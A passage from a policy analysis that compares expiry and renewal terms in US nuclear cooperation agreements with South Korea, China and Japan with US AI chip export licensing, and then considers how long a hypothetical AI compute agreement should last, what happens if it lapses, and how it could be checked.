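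Washington also had to consider the alliance. In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2010), Hibbs said it would be very difficult to refuse South Korea without damaging the wider relationship. He thought South Koreans would resent the suggestion that Washington's final argument was its military and political power over a smaller country.

The model predicts small concessions if both governments had a similar amount to lose, and the 2015 agreement roughly fits. Seoul gained easier exports and permission to have spent fuel reprocessed in Europe. Washington got the conditions that Congress had required since 1978. US law did not allow the American negotiators to offer another long agreement on the old terms, which gave them an advantage on those conditions that the model does not include.

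The expiry date probably helped Seoul more than automatic renewal would have. The old terms gave South Korea no advance consent, so it had more reason than Washington to want a change. Under automatic renewal, Washington could have kept those terms indefinitely and ignored requests to renegotiate. An expiry date gives a dissatisfied partner a chance to reopen the agreement, even if that partner is the recipient.

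### China: a large market with its own industry

China depended less on nuclear power than South Korea did. In 2015 its 26 operating reactors made up less than 2 percent of its generating capacity, according to the Congressional Research Service, though it was building 23 more. It could already enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel without American help. The US Commerce Department ranked China as the largest export market for American nuclear goods and services. So the two countries probably had about as much to lose if the agreement lapsed, and the United States may have had more.

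Assistant Secretary Countryman's defense of the agreement supports this reading. He told reporters that without nuclear trade the United States would have "less influence" over China's safety, security and export controls (Bradley 2015, *Discontinuing 123 Agreement with China Would Give Other Countries Foothold*). If he was right, a lapse would have reduced US influence as well as sales.

Sokolski doubted that China had good alternative suppliers and drew the opposite conclusion. In *US-China Civilian Nuclear Cooperative (123) Agreement*, he wrote that most industry experts expected China to rely on the AP1000 and its own version of that reactor. He also thought the United States had less to lose than officials claimed. Japanese and Kazakh companies owned all of Westinghouse, so its profits went abroad, and American factories made almost none of the goods that needed a Nuclear Regulatory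 Commission export license.

He probably understated the American stake, because American workers and suppliers did part of the work on each Chinese reactor regardless of who owned Westinghouse. But his argument about China's stake was good, because four AP1000s were half built and China still needed American pumps and other parts to finish them. A lapse could have hurt China badly in the short term, even if China could manage without American companies in the long term.

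In the renewed agreement, China received more generous consent to enrichment and reprocessing. The United States got IAEA safeguards on what it supplied and brought technology transfers under the agreement. CSIS's *Nuclear Cooperation with China* calls the technology provision unique and says it was reportedly meant to make China more responsive to demands for better export controls. Each side made concessions, which is consistent both with fairly equal stakes and with Sokolski's complaint that Washington could have asked for more and chose not to.

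### Japan: a large stake and little pressure

Japan had the most to lose of the three, because its recycling program depended on advance US consent. Another supplier could have sold Japan fuel, but the US would still have had consent rights over the spent fuel Japan already held.

The model suggests that if the agreement with Japan had expired in 2018, Washington could have obtained a concession in the text, such as a binding limit on plutonium. Because the agreement renewed automatically, Japan kept the old terms. The default outcome seems to have mattered more here than in the other two cases.

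Washington might not have used an expiry date to demand a limit, although that comparison assumes it would have. The Trump administration said it saw no reason to renegotiate, and a lapse would have hurt the United States too. Nephew writes that American companies take part in few foreign reactor projects, mostly through joint ventures with South Korean or Japanese firms. A lapse would have harmed some of those partners, as well as an ally whose help Washington wanted with North Korea.

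After the renewal, either government could still threaten to end the agreement, because it now needed to give only six months' notice. Foreign Minister Kono worried about this openly. Japan's promise to reduce its plutonium stockpile is about as large a concession as a doubtful threat might produce, but officials were already drafting that policy, so the threat may not have caused it.

### What the model leaves out

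In the model, each country is one person with one set of interests, but governments also have to defend a deal at home. Suppose the recipient would concede 3 out of its 10, and that accepting this in public would lose its leaders another 8 in support. They would end up with minus 1 and prefer a lapse. This helps explain why South Korea's negotiators cared so much about wording. Kim writes that the text had to give Seoul predictability while leaving Washington ways out of any obligation to approve enrichment or reprocessing by a certain date.

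Domestic politics affected the American position on China differently, because the companies and unions that a lapse would have hurt knew it and lobbied, while the benefits of a tougher agreement would have been spread across the country. Representative Brad Sherman told Bradley that unions saw the agreement as "a shot for jobs", though he worried that companies would license their technology and build nothing in the United States. An Associated Press report published by PBS said that even adding conditions would require unusual unity between Republicans and Democrats. The 4 in the model is therefore better understood as the harm a lapse would do to the people who influence the decision, which may be greater than the harm to the country.

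Concern about precedent explains the US refusal to let South Korea enrich uranium better than the expiry date does. Suppose consent would benefit South Korea by 5 and harm the United States by only 1 if it affected no other country. The two governments should then have been able to make a trade. But if three other countries used the decision to win the same permission, and each case harmed the United States by 2, the total harm would be 7, more than South Korea's gain, and Washington should refuse. According to Kim, the United States reasoned that accepting one country's right to enrich and reprocess would imply the same right for every member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

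Governments pay attention to the terms other countries get. South Korean negotiators wanted an agreement that combined parts of Japan's and India's. Sokolski warned in 2015 that China's new terms would tempt Japan to separate more plutonium and leave South Korea no choice but to demand the same freedom. South Korea has since asked for more, but its advocates mostly cite Japan rather than China. The Asan Institute has urged Seoul to use its skill in building reactors to bargain for blanket consent like Japan's. According to The Korea Daily's *South Korea seeks new nuclear deal with U.S.*, Seoul has also presented itself as the best partner for reviving the American nuclear industry.

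The Emirates' agreement includes this kind of comparison. Nephew notes that its terms must be "no less favorable" than those the United States gives others in the Middle East, and that the Emirates may withdraw if they are less favorable. If Saudi Arabia's 2026 agreement lets it enrich, the Emirates could use this clause to ask for the same, long before their own agreement expires in 2039. Such comparisons may become more common because the Trump administration wants at least 20 new agreements by early 2029, according to Orta.

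Governments also bargain over more than nuclear trade. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, reports that after the Saudi agreement was signed, Trump made it depend on Saudi recognition of Israel. The Asan Institute advised Seoul to use its reactor builders as leverage for better terms on tariffs as well as consent. A government with little bargaining power in nuclear supply can draw on its strength in other issues, but an unrelated demand can also hold up a nuclear agreement that both sides want.

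Time pressure affects both sides, but often less than in the model. The full 10 and 4 are at stake only if a lapse is permanent. If both governments expect to sign on the old terms six months late, the recipient might lose 1 and the supplier 0.8 during the gap, and the recipient would concede only 0.1 to avoid it. Power stations usually keep some fuel in stock, so a short gap might hurt equipment makers before it hurt utilities. Governments can also extend the old agreement, as Washington and Seoul did, which removes most of the pressure for a while.

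Congress has since required the secretary of state to try to renew or renegotiate agreements that expire within ten years of 18 December 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*. This makes an accidental lapse less likely. But partners such as Argentina and Brazil can also see that Washington must seek a renewal, so they have less reason to fear that it will let their agreements end.

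The table compares the three cases.

| Case | Default outcome | What each side sought | What each side obtained | How far expiry explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2015 | Lapse in 2014, postponed to 2016 | Seoul: advance consent to enrichment and pyroprocessing, and easier exports. Washington: the 1978 conditions and no new precedent | Seoul: easier exports, reprocessing in Europe and a route to later decisions. Washington: the 1978 conditions, without consenting to enrichment or full pyroprocessing | Partly. It made both governments negotiate and let Seoul reopen the old terms, but precedent better explains the American refusal |
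| China, 2015 | Lapse | Beijing: continued access to American reactors and technology. Washington: continued sales, with more control over material and technology | Beijing: another 30 years and broader consent. Washington: continued sales, IAEA safeguards and technology transfers under the agreement | Partly. It allowed both governments to change the terms, but American commercial interests limited what Washington demanded |
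| Japan, 2018 | Automatic renewal | Tokyo: to keep its advance consent. Washington: no new text, but apparently a smaller plutonium stockpile | Tokyo: the same consent, now open to termination on six months' notice. Washington: a Japanese policy of reducing the stockpile, outside the agreement | The lack of an expiry date largely explains the unchanged text. The new notice period may explain a small part of the policy |

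## Time limits in current AI chip and data-center arrangements

The United States controls AI chip exports mainly through licensing, much as it controlled nuclear exports to China after 2018. No US law makes chip exports depend on an agreement between governments, as Section 123 does for reactors. Instead, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses sales or approves particular buyers in advance. Some of these permissions expire, but the expiry date limits only how long a supplier may ship chips, not how long a data center may run the chips it has received.

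### Four-year licenses

An export license is generally valid for four years under *Part 750*, the licensing section of BIS's export regulations (March 2026 text). BIS can set a different period, and it usually grants a longer one for projects that take several years. The license also limits quantity, so a company with a license for 10,000 chips has to stop when it has shipped all of them or when the license expires, whichever comes first.

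A license's end date guarantees the buyer very little, because BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any license "without notice". It can also order a shipment already at sea to be returned or unloaded. In 2025 the Commerce Department suspended licenses to export parts for Chinese nuclear plants, which showed that it is willing to stop exports before a license expires.

Nothing in Part 750 requires a data center to return chips that have already arrived, or to switch them off, when the license runs out. The closest requirement applies to licenses for temporary exports, where an exporter who decides not to bring the goods back must apply for permission to leave them abroad.

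After delivery, buyers may still have to follow conditions attached to the export license, such as limits on who can use the chips. Those conditions end if BIS later allows exports of the same item without a license. An AI chip could reach that point within a few years, as newer models overtake it and BIS raises its thresholds, while the obligations on nuclear material last much longer.

US policy on chip sales to China has changed much more often than every four years. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) traces the changes from April 2025, when the Trump administration announced a ban on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the export thresholds. The administration reversed the ban a few months later and decided in December to allow the far more powerful H200 as well. The following month, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors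 Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would review H200 applications case by case instead of presuming denial, as they had until then.

The new rule limits sales by quantity. Exporters may ship to China up to half as many of each chip as they sell in the United States. Khawam estimates that this allows nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Chinese buyers need Beijing's permission as well as a US license, and Beijing has also used its approvals to limit sales. It told companies not to buy the H20 and to pause orders for the H200, and later gave some of them conditional permission.

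### Data centers approved in advance

BIS can also approve a data center operator once and let suppliers ship to it without a license for each sale. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created this status, called data-center validated end user. The status resembles the advance consent in some nuclear agreements.

A data-center operator's Validated End-User (VEU) authorization has no end date. According to the November 2024 text of BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, BIS can revise, suspend or revoke it at any time. Twice a year the operator must report which chips it holds, how it is using them, who its customers are and what they are doing. It must also let US officials inspect its records on site. BIS can therefore check on an operator regularly without an expiry date to prompt a review.

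An operator may use the equipment only at its own facilities in the approved country. That restriction covers anything obtained under the status, so it probably still applies to chips already delivered when the status is revoked. But the regulation has no procedure for shutting those chips down. Revocation mainly means that future shipments need licenses again.

In January 2025 the Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule", which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, tied some validated end user approvals to agreements between governments. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748—Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces the terms for two versions of validated end user status. A "national" validated end user has approval for one country, and in most countries outside a group of close US allies it qualifies only if its government has an arrangement with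 Washington. A "universal" validated end user is based in the United States or a close ally and can use its approval in many countries.

If either government rescinds the arrangement, BIS may revoke the national status and a universal validated end user's ability "to operate in that country". This could require an American cloud company to close its data centers there. More likely, the company could no longer use its status to import chips, because the penalties in the supplement are loss of status, refusal of licenses or chip allocations, and whatever else US law provides. On either reading, revocation depends on a government's decision to withdraw, and the supplement sets no date for the arrangement to expire.

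These terms may not have much force. Trump rescinded the diffusion rule in 2025, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026), but the supplement was still in the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026. The terms are better evidence of how officials thought such a link could work than of how BIS treats data centers now.

### From open-ended to yearly permission: the Korean plants in China

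The clearest recent example of a time limit involves chipmaking equipment. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, partly with American machines. Washington restricted exports of such machines to China in 2022 but let the two companies keep receiving them as validated end users. BIS's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023) updated the list of equipment they could receive in October 2023. The permission was in practice indefinite, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026).

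The arrangement lasted just over two years after that. On 29 August 2025 the Trump administration called it a "loophole" in BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). The formal rule, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), came out on 2 September and took effect 120 days later, on 31 December. It removed the entries for Samsung and SK Hynix, and one for a Dalian factory that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. BIS did not have to ask for public comment first. The companies got about four months' notice, less than the six months Washington would have to give Japan to end the two countries' nuclear agreement.

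BIS expected the change to produce 1,000 extra license applications a year. To reduce the burden, the Commerce Department proposed a yearly "site license". The companies list the types and quantities of equipment they will need, and officials review the whole list, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Washington approved shipments for 2026 shortly before the old status ended, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. The companies have to apply again for each year from 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025).

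The first renewal was still unsettled in early November 2026, with less than two months left. SK Hynix was negotiating a 2027 license for equipment to keep the Dalian factory running, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). If the talks ran past December, the factory could keep running on the machines already installed, but American suppliers could not send licensed equipment to replace them, so the effect would grow as machines wore out.

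SK Hynix also wants separate licenses to fill an empty production hall in Dalian. It says the revenue would help its American subsidiary, Solidigm, build two factories in New York for about $45 billion. Solidigm executives have met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler has maintained that Washington does not want more American equipment used to expand or upgrade production in China, though his department has not formally refused the licenses. SK Hynix also faces a deadline, because a federal tax credit for the New York investment expires at the end of the year.

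This looks like the kind of bargaining that a fixed expiry makes possible, but no public evidence shows that Washington has made the 2027 license depend on the New York factories. SK Hynix connected the investment to the Dalian expansion, which would have needed approval even under a four-year license.

Samsung and SK Hynix are planning more than a year ahead, even though they receive permission one year at a time. Samsung is converting its Xi'an factory to a more advanced type of memory chip and aims to process 40,000 wafers a month by December 2027, a year after its current authorization ends, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*. SK Hynix is also upgrading, and both companies say they are consulting Washington closely, but Reuters could not establish how many of the necessary licenses they have. BIS said in 2025 that it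 did not intend to license upgrades, so either it has relaxed that position or the companies are betting that it will.

The restrictions make the factories difficult to refit, which has also contributed to a loss of market share to the Chinese manufacturer YMTC. YMTC had 38.5 percent of China's market for this kind of memory in the second quarter of 2026. It is hard to tell how much of the loss is due to the yearly term, since a ban on upgrades would hurt the factories under a license of any length.

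### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

The best-known AI chip arrangements between governments are those the United States has with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, and governments and companies signed AI infrastructure agreements worth billions of dollars. Chip exports still needed US approval, and on 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had authorized exports to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart.

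The approval let both companies buy "up to 35,000" of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips, according to a January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington research group. That could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 in total. Either number is small compared with the plans for the region. A one-gigawatt data center needs roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would fill about 7 percent of one such site, and 70,000 about 14 percent.

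The Commerce Department made the approval depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The memo urges the department to publish those requirements and to say how long delivery should take after an approval. Without a schedule, a company could finish a building and then wait for its chips while newer models came onto the market.

The memo mentions no expiry date or renewal procedure. If the department issued ordinary licenses and did not specify another period, suppliers would have until about November 2029 to ship. The companies could easily reach the quantity limit well before then, and they would need another approval to buy more. The chip limit in each Gulf approval may therefore work much like an expiry date, because it determines when the buyer has to apply again.

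The larger expansion depends on a political promise that later approvals will follow. The memo calls the November decision a legal and regulatory mechanism for a "massive compute buildup". That precedent makes the next approval more likely but does not oblige the Commerce Department to grant it. If the US government changed its mind, the Gulf companies could keep running the chips they had but would have no evident legal right to the rest.

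The next table compares the arrangements by what they limit.

| Arrangement | How long suppliers may ship | Effect on equipment already delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary license | Usually four years, up to a set quantity | Conditions on use may continue; no general duty to return it or switch it off |
| Data-center validated end user | No end date, but BIS can revoke the status | Limits on use and location probably continue |
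| Yearly licenses for Korean plants in China | One year, up to a set quantity | The factory can keep using it |
| November 2025 approval for G42 and Humain | No end date in the Middle East Institute's account; a limit of 35,000 chips | Security and reporting requirements apply |
| Broader Gulf plans | No permission to ship without further approvals | None |

### Attempts to require agreements between governments

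For countries that were neither close allies nor banned, the 2025 diffusion rule would have capped sales to buyers without special status at 50,000 advanced chips per country. The cap would have doubled to 100,000 if the government signed a formal agreement with Washington, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. An operator that became a national validated end user could have bought up to 320,000 chips, more than the 50,000 that an agreement would have added to its country's cap.

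The Trump administration considered something similar in early 2026. According to TrendForce, a draft rule that Reuters obtained might have required a foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips to secure assurances between its government and the US government. An installation of nearly 200,000 chips might have had to accept on-site inspections by US officials. Even orders of fewer than 1,000 chips could have required a license. An industry source told Axios that the draft was essentially "diffusion 2.0".

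The Commerce Department sent the draft rule to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason, according to *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026). The published accounts of the draft describe size thresholds but mention no date on which a government's assurances would have lapsed.

BIS can already ask for such assurances in individual cases. When BIS would otherwise have to reject an application, Part 750 allows the State Department to ask the foreign government for an assurance that the buyer will use the goods properly. The usual 90-day limit for deciding the application is suspended in the meantime. Each assurance covers one export, and Part 750 does not set a term for it.

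### Time limits in bills before Congress

Most of the time limits that Congress has considered would apply to China and a few other adversaries. On 21 January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to approve the AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced by its Republican chair, Representative Brian Mast. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), offered in June, would add a version of the act to a larger bill. The same approach had already failed for the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. That act passed the Senate but was left out of the final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

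Mast's amendment would end all existing licenses for advanced AI chips going to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or to companies based there. BIS would have to deny new applications within one business day. This ban would last until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The amendment sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration could limit the ban to a few weeks by submitting one quickly, or prolong it by not submitting one.

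Once the ban ended, the Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a license. For notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is often away, the minimum would be 60 days. Congress could pass a joint resolution to block the export, but the president could veto the resolution, as with a nuclear agreement.

Khawam traces this procedure to the law on arms sales. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions under that law to block arms sales, and none has succeeded. They have had more influence before the formal notice, during a confidential review that typically lasts 20 to 40 days. If a senior committee member objects then, the State Department generally holds the sale back. Mast's amendment copies the formal notice but does not require the earlier review, so the committees would have less power over chips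 than over arms unless the Commerce Department adopted the same custom.

The most advanced chips would have no review period. BIS would have to refuse every license for chips such as Nvidia's best Blackwell models, and for less powerful data-center chips that were first marketed after 1 January 2026 and exceeded a lower threshold. China could then buy only older models, which would fall further behind each year. BIS could not change the thresholds until 24 months after it submitted the strategy. If it submitted the strategy in January 2027, the thresholds would stay fixed until the end of Trump's term.

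The amendment would loosen controls for data centers in the Gulf and most other places. "Trusted" American companies could send chips abroad without the usual licenses if they met yearly audit or attestation requirements and kept most of their computing power in the United States. Once running, the chips would have to "remain under the ownership and control" of the company or its subsidiary, with no end date. An American cloud company could run a data center in Abu Dhabi indefinitely on these terms, but the exemption would no longer cover the chips if it sold them to a local owner.

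## How renewal terms would work in an AI compute agreement

In an AI compute agreement, governments would set conditions for exporting large numbers of advanced AI chips or operating them abroad. Published proposals focus on what the United States should ask for in return for the chips. For example, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, want recipients to cut ownership ties to China, meet American security standards and report regularly on where the chips are. Such proposals rarely discuss how long an agreement should last or what should happen when it ends, so most answers to those questions are inferences from the nuclear cases.

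### Reactors need fuel, and chips need replacing

A power reactor can run for 40 to 60 years, but its operator has to refuel it every year or two. The supplier can therefore withhold fuel at any point in the reactor's life, even if the operator can eventually find another supplier. An AI chip runs on electricity, which the host country provides, so Washington has no fuel to withhold once a data center has installed its chips.

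The United States can still withhold newer chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write that AI chips last only three to five years, which makes the threat of refusing future licenses the strongest US tool for making a buyer comply.

Investors disagree about how long AI chips last, which matters because a technology company that spreads their cost over too many years overstates its profits. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), argues that heat and electrical stress wear chips out, and that faster new chips make three-year-old ones uneconomic even when they still work. The investor Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025), which also cites a note from the research firm Alpine Macro calling such fears overstated. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation*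 (2025) also argues for a longer life. Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five in January 2025, according to IntuitionLabs, but Digital Citizen reports that rental prices are rising even for older Nvidia chips.

After a cutoff, operators would probably keep their chips longer than they do now. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) predicts that operators with limited power will stop running Nvidia's H100 chips once newer ones are widely available. Operators that could not buy newer chips would not have that reason to retire the old ones. A government planning a cutoff should therefore assume that chips will stay in use for at least five years.

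Washington could also withhold software updates, technical support and access to American cloud services. A company could block access to a model hosted in the United States within a day, but a data center denied updates could run for a long time on the software it had already installed. Losing cloud access would hurt a buyer that depends on American models, but would matter much less to one that runs its own models.

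Engineers have proposed chips that would need something like fuel. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design in which each chip has a usage allowance that falls as it computes, so the operator would have to keep obtaining new licenses. The security circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. But nobody has built a working prototype, and Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. Even if chipmakers started now, the chips would not be widespread until 2032 at the earliest, so an agreement signed soon could not depend on them.

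### How quickly a cutoff would hurt

Suppose the United States delivers 100 units of computing power to a country in the first year and increases deliveries by 50 percent each year, and each chip lasts five years. After five deliveries, the country has 100 + 150 + 225 + 337.5 + 506.25, or about 1,319 units. The United States then stops all deliveries.

One year after deliveries stop, the first 100 units have retired and 92 percent of the stock still works. But that is only 62 percent of the 1,978 units the country would have had if deliveries had continued. After three years, 64 percent of the original stock still works, which is 19 percent of what the country would have had with continued deliveries.

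Growth of 50 percent a year is well below the current rate. *Data Insights*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That figure is worldwide, and one country's imports could grow faster or slower. Epoch AI also sees some signs of a slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. The table applies the higher rate and shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

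| Yearly growth in deliveries | Chip life | Share of stock working after one year | Share of what continued supply would have given | Share of stock working after three years | Share of what continued supply would have given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 5 years | 92% | 62% | 64% | 19% |
| 2.5 times | 5 years | 98% | 39% | 85% | 5% |
| 2.5 times | 3 years | 90% | 36% | 0% | 0% |

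At the current growth rate, most of a country's chips are nearly new when the cutoff comes, so they keep working for years. But the country falls behind faster, because it misses much larger deliveries. A buyer trying to compete with the world's leading AI companies would feel the loss within a year, while a government using the chips for intelligence work could continue with the ones it had. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think even tens of thousands of chips are enough for sophisticated intelligence analysis and nuclear weapons modeling.

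The remaining chips would also become more useful. Better methods halve the compute needed to train a model of a given capability about every eight months, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025). After three years, the same training would need about one twenty-third of the compute. In the example with 2.5-fold growth and five-year chips, the country would have 85 percent of its old stock but could train models that would have required 19 times that old stock three years earlier. This estimate combines two trends that may not last, and it assumes that the country's engineers keep up with the best methods. If they do, a cutoff would leave the country far behind its competitors, but its AI systems would still improve.

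### How long the agreement should last

A 30-year term suits a reactor, which may take a decade to plan and build and then has to earn back its cost. A data center would replace its chips about six times in that time.

Limits on quantity would also go out of date quickly. The record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, a limit equal to the capacity of the world's largest data center on the day of signing would be about 3 percent of the largest one's capacity three years later. The buyer would soon want a higher limit. Washington might want to change other terms, such as those on security, as the models running on the chips became more capable.

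Washington can refuse or suspend licenses before an agreement expires. An expiry date is still useful because it makes both governments reconsider terms that neither can change alone, such as consent already given and the buyer's duties.

The time needed for negotiation limits how short the term can be. The United States and South Korea took almost five years to renegotiate their nuclear agreement. AI negotiators could start from an existing text, but with a two-year term they would barely finish one renewal before the next began. Five years seems a reasonable compromise, with talks starting two years before the term ends, as the nuclear agreements with the Philippines and Singapore require. This is a judgment based on the nuclear cases and how fast chips age, and three or seven years would also be defensible.

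### What happens if nobody renews

Unlike reactor exports, chip exports could legally continue after an agreement lapsed. The end of an AI compute agreement would have an effect only if the Commerce Department wrote into its licenses or regulations that deliveries stop when the agreement ends, or if Congress required this.

An accidental lapse would hurt the buyer. A utility may hold enough fuel to get through a short gap. At current growth rates, however, a data center company that missed a year's deliveries would have 39 percent of the compute it had planned. The American chipmaker would lose the sale. Automatic renewal would prevent such lapses, but it could leave old terms in force for decades without review, as in Japan.

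A limited extension would avoid both problems. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares the exit terms of the START arms control treaties. New START, the later treaty, ran for ten years and allowed a renewal of "no more than five years". South Korea's nuclear agreement similarly continues for one further five-year period.

An AI compute agreement could allow a single one-year extension, with deliveries held at the previous year's level. In the example with 2.5-fold growth, the buyer would have 64 percent of the compute it had planned, compared with 39 percent if deliveries stopped completely. Its existing projects could continue, but it would still have a strong reason to finish the negotiations. No published proposal appears to include such a freeze.

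### Which exports to approve in advance

Advance consent should not outlast its purpose, as US consent for Japan to reprocess spent fuel outlasted Japan's prototype breeder reactor. In an AI compute agreement, advance consent could cover a fixed quantity of compute and expire at the end of the agreement's term.

Published estimates offer a starting point for the quantity. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought in May 2025 that exporting tens of thousands of chips over two to three years would be a manageable risk. They warned that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalent chips over two years would put Gulf companies on track to build data centers on the scale of the world's leaders. Egan similarly advises supplying partners with less computing power than the most advanced systems need, and keeping the training of those systems in the United States and its closest allies.

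Washington could therefore approve smaller deliveries and replacements for failed chips in advance, and decide on very large sites case by case. It would have to define the threshold for a very large site relative to the largest data centers, because 400,000 H100s will be a modest number in a few years. New Lines Institute (2026) has proposed tiered security rules for chips in the United Arab Emirates, and Washington could combine these with tiers based on quantity.

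The agreement would need a consent right over certain uses of the chips, such as training models above a set size or renting large amounts of compute to Chinese customers. Approving quantities alone would not be enough, because operators can change how they use the chips. A company with enough chips linked by a fast network can use them to answer customers' questions one month and train a new model the next. By contrast, a country that wants to separate plutonium needs a reprocessing plant, which inspectors can see. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest restricting remote training by Chinese customers and requiring US authorization for any resale of the chips.

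### Checks between renewals

Five years is a long time to leave data centers unexamined, so an AI compute agreement would need yearly checks.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists what an inspection system might confirm: how much compute went into training, the resulting model's type and size, whether the developer completed safety tests, and where others may use the model. Ansari notes that cloud companies already keep billing records showing which chips a customer used and for how long. In tests at cooperative data centers, software that analyzes signals such as power use identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

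Yearly checks may also become too infrequent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival countries to pause frontier AI development. As compute grows during the pause, a country that secretly breaks the agreement can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In one example, cooperation lasts for 18.9 months before the temptation to cheat becomes too strong. That figure is no guide to the term of an export agreement, which doesn't require anyone to pause, but the reasoning does apply to inspections. If a site's compute doubles, it can complete a forbidden training run in about half the time, and inspectors may have to visit twice as often to catch it.

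A failed check should lead to a penalty that Washington would actually impose. Threats to end a whole agreement are often not credible, as the bargaining model showed. With chips, Washington could start by delaying one shipment or canceling the next year's growth, which would harm the buyer and the American supplier much less than a complete cutoff. Reactor sales offer fewer chances for small penalties, because countries order reactors rarely and in large units.

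Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that Washington should sign an agreement only if the buyer gives it enough information and leverage to reduce or end the buyer's access to compute after a violation. They acknowledge that foreign governments will want to avoid this.

### Obligations that outlast the agreement

If the buyer's duties ended with the agreement, the buyer could resell its chips to China the next day. The rules on resale, location reports, inspections and military use should therefore last as long as the chips work, as the nuclear rules do for material and equipment. This is easier to ask of a chip buyer, because few chips delivered in the last year of an agreement would still be in use ten years later, while spent fuel can remain subject to US conditions for many decades.

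Reporting has to continue without a gap, because it is hard to find chips again after losing track of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones. It adds that smaller hidden sites become a concern as the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls. Old chips that seemed harmless when the agreement ended might therefore become dangerous later.

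The agreement could also give Washington the right to buy the chips back at market value after a breach, like the right in Japan's nuclear agreement. Chips lose value quickly, so a buyback would become cheaper each year. But a government that had already broken the agreement might refuse to hand the chips over. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, some supporters of tight controls fear that a host government could seize data centers if it expected a major breakthrough, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

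Ownership by American companies would reduce this risk but not remove it. According to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, the preliminary deal with the Emirates for 500,000 chips a year would give 20 percent to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies with data centers there. Washington could order those American companies to stop serving certain customers or shut down, even after the agreement ended. It would have much less influence over G42's share.

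No term of the agreement could recall a model that the buyer had already trained. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, and the finished weights are stored in a computer file. The buyer can copy this file onto ordinary storage drives, move it to another country and run the model there on far fewer chips than training required. Taking back the chips used for training would not affect the file.

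Inspectors couldn't confirm that a government had deleted every copy of a model, either. They can detect when plutonium is missing from a store, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the broader point that people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely, whereas nuclear technology depends on scarce materials. The closest nuclear parallel to a copied model is the reactor know-how that Westinghouse gave China.

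Controls on models therefore have to work before and during training. An agreement could require US consent before the largest training runs, and strict security wherever an American company stores its model weights abroad. If the buyer's promise not to share a model continued after the agreement ended, it would still be useful, because breaking it would give Washington grounds for sanctions.

### Investors need certainty

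A data center can cost billions of dollars, and lenders may not want to finance one if its supply of chips could end after five years. Companies already struggle with uncertain licensing. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Microsoft repeatedly complained about how long it took to get licenses for its partnership with G42, even after G42 had reportedly sold its Chinese investments and removed its Huawei equipment.

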